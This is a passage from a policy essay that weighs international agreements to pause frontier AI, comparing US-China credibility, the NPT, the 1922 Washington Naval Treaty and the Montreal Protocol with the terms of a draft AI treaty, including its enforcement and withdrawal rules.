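China would have its own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020. Before Trump abandoned the nuclear deal, IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits. In 2020, a WTO panel ruled that Trump's tariffs on China broke trade rules. The United States appealed to a court that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

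American law also gives less assurance than Dodge and Hochberg assume. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress can write exceptions into that law, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Courts and a free press would still make a large secret programme at an American company harder to sustain than one in China.

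In most of these cases, the United States abandoned its commitments openly, which is less dangerous to the other side than secret cheating. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a country that received such notice early in an AI pause could resume its own work in time. It would get no such warning of a secret AI program modeled on Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

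Domestic politics makes a lasting American commitment difficult. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president can more easily make an informal agreement, but a successor can drop it. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel did not survive the change of administration. A pledge by Biden and Xi that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons did survive, but it was easy to keep because neither military is known to have wanted anything else.

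In China the central government faces less opposition but does not fully control its own officials. Local leaders gain promotion through growth and investment, and an AI laboratory brings both. During the national campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A Chinese promise to limit AI could fail in the provinces in the same way, even if the leadership meant it. Beijing's own incentive to comply may also weaken, because China has reason to keep a treaty that supplies foreign chips while it needs them, but would lose less by leaving if it made enough of its own.

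The two governments also seem to want different things from their talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the earlier dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States treated it as a matter of security and technology governance. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the next dialogue, in September 2026, took place within the trade negotiations. That gives economic officials a large role and makes it easier for either side to trade an AI limit for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

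Later that month the two countries agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both have good reason to use it, because neither wants to mistake a runaway AI system for an attack. The November understanding on military AI may require less of them. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, it requires only that humans always be involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that someone switched the system on, so both armed forces could comply without changing anything. A limit on frontier research would be the first AI agreement to require either government to give up much, and neither has offered one yet.

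## Treaties that give some states more rights than others

If the United States and China agreed on an AI slowdown, they would need most other countries to accept it. Few of those countries can build frontier models today, so a treaty would probably give them different rights and duties from the two leaders. Three earlier treaties set unequal terms for their members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives five states a permanent status that no other state can gain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ratio between the battle fleets of five countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries more time to comply than rich ones and later paid them to do so.

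### Five permanent nuclear powers

The NPT took effect in 1970. Article IX, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

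Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in its peaceful programmes. In exchange, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI requires every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That article sets no deadline and provides no inspectors. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and China is enlarging its arsenal. Frustrated states negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons altogether. It has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

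During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan also complained that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and might learn trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian facilities to inspectors as well. All five nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements of this kind, but each chooses which sites to list, and the IAEA inspects only a few of them. The leading AI states could similarly offer to admit inspectors to commercial data centres but not military ones. That would spread the burden on companies more fairly without revealing much about a secret state project.

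India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, which Indian officials have long called discriminatory. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States and others imposed sanctions, most of which they lifted within a few years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, gave India a waiver to buy reactors and fuel. India thus gained one of the main benefits of NPT membership without giving up its nuclear weapons.

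North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left. Article X lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost at once, arguing that the old notice still counted. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nothing in the treaty had required it to give up the nuclear equipment and knowledge it had gained as a member.

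Even so, about 190 states belong to the NPT, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. After that, the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue.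 Unequal status was therefore not the direct cause of these failures, but Iran's complaint did concern status, since two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities that the IAEA was entitled to inspect in a state without nuclear weapons.

### Fixed ratios for battle fleets

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the great naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Hughes also wanted to fix American, British and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 10:10:6. The treaty followed the proposal closely. These are its limits, in tons, from "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922):

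| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Capital ships as a share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Japan's naval experts had wanted 70%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. One of the codebreakers revealed this in a 1931 book, which deepened Japanese resentment.

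In return, Japan got Article XIX, which barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without such bases, the American and British fleets would have struggled to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little, because Congress was unlikely to pay for the bases in peacetime. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

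All the major navies looked for ways around the limits. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, but it didn't cap the total, so countries competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. Each country could also build two large aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the United States used a clause about protection against aircraft and submarines to add 3,000 tons to each of its two. Some governments lied about the size of their ships. In 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard workers discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons.

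A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the total tonnage of cruisers and again gave Japan less than it wanted. Later that year, a nationalist gunman shot the Japanese prime minister who had accepted it. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told the Americans that Japan's basic policy was to end "the ratio system". In a statement in Papers Past's *Full Security*, the Japanese government objected to its "inferior ratio" and proposed one upper limit for all countries. The American government replied, in an answer printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), that it favoured equal security over equal armaments. On this view, a country with coasts on two oceans needs more ships to be equally safe.

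Japan's notice ended the treaty for all five members after 31 December 1936. Secretary of State Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and few people in the West were alarmed. The *Los Angeles Times* greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

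The ratio gave Japanese nationalists a grievance that was easy to explain, but equal limits would probably not have kept Japan in the treaty. By late 1934 its navy was already designing the *Yamato* class of battleships, which would be nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. Costlow argues that the 1922 limits reflected what politicians in Washington, London and Tokyo already wanted. On that account, the treaty worked while they still wanted those limits, and it could not survive once the armed forces came to dominate Japanese politics.

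### Extra time and money under the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and its members later agreed to stop making them. Rich countries had to stop by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year had until the end of 2009.

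China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol on its original terms, because they would have had to pay to replace CFCs when rich countries had largely caused the problem. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, such as converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since put more than $4 billion into the fund. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and a formal vote needs a majority in each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

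Members could also request exemptions for essential uses. They had to show that health, safety or the functioning of society depended on the chemical and that it had no practical alternative. A technical panel reviewed each request before the members voted on it. The main exemption covered asthma inhalers, and it shrank as drug companies developed inhalers without CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by proving that it met the protocol's requirements. South Korea had expanded its own CFC production but joined in 1992, partly because it risked losing export markets. Every country now belongs to the protocol.

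In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was breaking the ban. Air measurements at remote stations showed that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about 25% after 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas. A second team used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei.

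China's government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions were back near their earlier level. The violation lasted about six years, and the other members imposed no formal penalty. Scientists could discover it without anyone's permission because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

### How much cheap substitutes explain

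The treaties' amendment records are more useful than their ages for comparing the two kinds of inequality. Members of the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly tightened its limits and added new chemicals, most recently in 2016, while members of the older NPT have never amended their treaty.

The terms of the Montreal Protocol help explain this. Developing countries' special treatment had an end date, so rich countries could expect equal limits eventually. Poorer members received money and a real vote on how to spend it. No country had to accept a permanently lower rank, as Japan did in 1922 and most NPT members still do.

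Giving up CFCs was also cheap. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates from the 1980s that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. The expected benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, were about $3.6 trillion, or $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. A country that expects to gain that much has little reason to cheat, even if everyone else does. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and stood to profit from selling replacements.

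Compliance was worse where substitutes were expensive. American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement for methyl bromide, a pesticide rich countries were supposed to stop using by 2005. That year, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The Chinese foam makers returned to CFC-11 partly because its legal replacement had become scarcer and more expensive.

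The Kyoto Protocol on climate change treated developing countries even more generously by setting no limits on their emissions. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that did not also limit developing countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The comparison is imperfect because Kyoto set no date for developing countries to accept limits, and substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive at the time. But it shows that lenient terms for poorer countries are not enough to make a treaty work if the richest countries find it too expensive.

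Rich countries were probably willing to act on CFCs mainly because substitutes were cheap. China and India were still refusing to join when those substitutes already existed, so the fund and the grace period better explain why they joined when they did.

Frontier AI has no cheap substitute. Existing models and specialised systems could provide many of its benefits, but a government that wants the military or economic advantage of having the best AI would not see them as equivalent. A ten-year grace period would also defeat the purpose of a pause, because a trailing state that kept developing AI would soon take the lead. Leading states could more plausibly copy the fund, by giving poorer members cheap access to the best existing models or to computing power for medicine and science.

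### What an AI treaty would ask of other states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would apply the same training limits to every member, including the United States and China, which makes it more equal than the NPT in that respect. However, some members would have more power than others to govern it.

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's Executive Council, although the council could add members. The two would have to agree on the budget, the choice of director-general and overall policy, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical body. The council could invite other states to join some discussions. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that rules for a fast-changing technology must be quick to change, and that this is harder when many governments have to consent.

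Other members would have less protection than they have under the NPT. An NPT amendment must be approved by a majority of all members and by the five nuclear powers, and it binds only the states that ratify it. An amendment to the draft AI treaty would take effect for everyone once the council agreed. Brazil, for example, could be bound by a stricter research ban it had opposed, and its only remedy would be to leave.

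Ordinary members would also have to accept foreign inspectors and American and Chinese control over medium-sized training runs. In return, they could keep using AI chips under supervision, buy new ones with a presumption of approval and continue research on particular applications. The United States and China would pay for the treaty's regular budget. The main benefit would be safety from an uncontrolled superintelligence, but that would matter only to governments that believe in the danger.

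A pause would also preserve much of the current ranking of countries in AI. Since the draft would leave existing models in use, American and Chinese companies could keep selling theirs, while a country that had not yet trained a comparable model could no longer train one. Its companies could download open-weight models but adapt them only to a limited extent. The NPT's 1967 cut-off similarly favoured states that had already tested nuclear weapons.

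China would also have grievances. The draft restricts research on better AI chips and how to make them, which would keep China behind in an industry where it is trying to catch up. The United States could also veto sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the treaty's disadvantages. Both complaints can be valid, because a halt would leave American companies with better models today but take away the larger advantage they expect from continuing.

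Washington would be reluctant to agree to a compromise based on the 5:3 ratio that Japan accepted in 1922, which would allow China 60% as much AI compute as the United States. Parrack put American compute at about nine times China's. If the American total stayed at 9 units, China's could grow from 1 unit to 5.4. If China's stayed at 1, the United States would have to cut its own by about 81%, to 1.67. A freeze would hold China at 11% of the American total, a much smaller share than the 60% that Japan came to resent.

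### Whether a small group may write the rules

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a different small group, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI regulation, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that the coalition would lack legitimacy because countries expected to follow its rules would have no part in writing them. Many developing countries are highly exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. A coalition would also struggle to verify compliance, since it could inspect its allies but not the rivals it most needed to check. Ryan proposes starting a UN process on verification and giving a body with wider membership the power to restrict dangerous systems.

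Supporters of unequal treaties usually argue that very few states can build frontier AI, so an agreement among those few would remove most of the danger. Nearly 200 governments could spend years negotiating a text while the technology advanced. At review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, a dispute between two members can easily block a decision that most of the others support.

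That reply works better for a council of the United States and China than for a coalition of democracies, which would leave out China, the second-strongest AI power. It also does not answer the complaint about legitimacy, because a small country can suffer from an AI disaster without being able to cause one. Companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so those countries' governments could also demand a say in exchange for their cooperation.

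Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China claims it and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not an NPT member but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan might be much less willing to admit inspectors from a body where Beijing has a veto.

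The NPT negotiations offer a compromise between speed and legitimacy. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and other countries then negotiated changes. The superpowers kept their status, and in return non-nuclear states secured a stronger right to peaceful technology and the article on disarmament. Washington and Beijing could similarly write the first draft of an AI treaty, and other states could bargain for votes on amendments or guaranteed access to existing models.

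### Pressure on states that stay outside

The AI draft would start with trade restrictions on non-members. Members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would need the treaty body's permission to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include the processors in phones and many cars. If the body refused, a non-member's whole economy would suffer, including industries unrelated to frontier AI.

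Trade measures can also restrict what a country sells. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI adequately. Members would refuse goods from uncertified countries if they were made using AI. This would give exporters a reason to support a slowdown at home, but customs officers could rarely tell whether a factory had used a forbidden model. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in 1993 that it was impractical.

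If trade limits failed, the draft's members could freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a dangerous project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

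The legal basis for attacking a state to stop a training run is weak. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. Most lawyers think the right of self-defence applies only when an armed attack has occurred or is imminent, and a training run would rarely meet that test. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia, Britain and France could veto this, as could the United States and China.

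Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert hacking and eventually with attacks on power supplies or data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The three argue that the major powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend.

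Nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable event, but AI improves gradually, so governments may disagree about which step justifies an attack. A state can hide a project, spread it over many sites or move it underground. Threats of sabotage also restrain weak countries more than strong ones. The United States could credibly threaten a data centre in a small country, but that country could hardly threaten one in Texas.

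Attempts to stop nuclear programmes by force or sanctions have had mixed results. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed and damaged Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors knowing less about what remained. UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

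### The price of leaving

Finke argues that states will want a plausible way out of an AI agreement because their views of its risks and benefits may change quickly. Without one, some might refuse to join and others might cheat, but if members can leave too easily, nobody can rely on them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has no end date and makes leaving very difficult. A member must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must send its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or have them disabled. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent a state from collecting chips as a member and then leaving with them, which is roughly what North Korea did with nuclear technology.

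Treaty terms such as the surrender clause would discourage states from joining, especially those that already own many chips. A country with few chips could join at little risk and would gain access to more. The United States has the most to lose from the clause, but nobody could easily force it to comply, so in practice the clause would bind weaker members most tightly. Scher and colleagues mention mutual off switches as a stronger alternative, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's data centres. Each government would then have to trust its main rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

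Finke proposes gentler terms for an agreement among China and the NATO countries. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly started to build one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

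A short fixed term makes an agreement easier to join, but companies that expected it to lapse could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day after. The members might then be too afraid of one another's preparations to let it end calmly, or too suspicious to renew it. The NPT avoided an early deadline by setting its renewal decision 25 years ahead, but few governments would accept a limit on AI for that long without knowing what they might be giving up.
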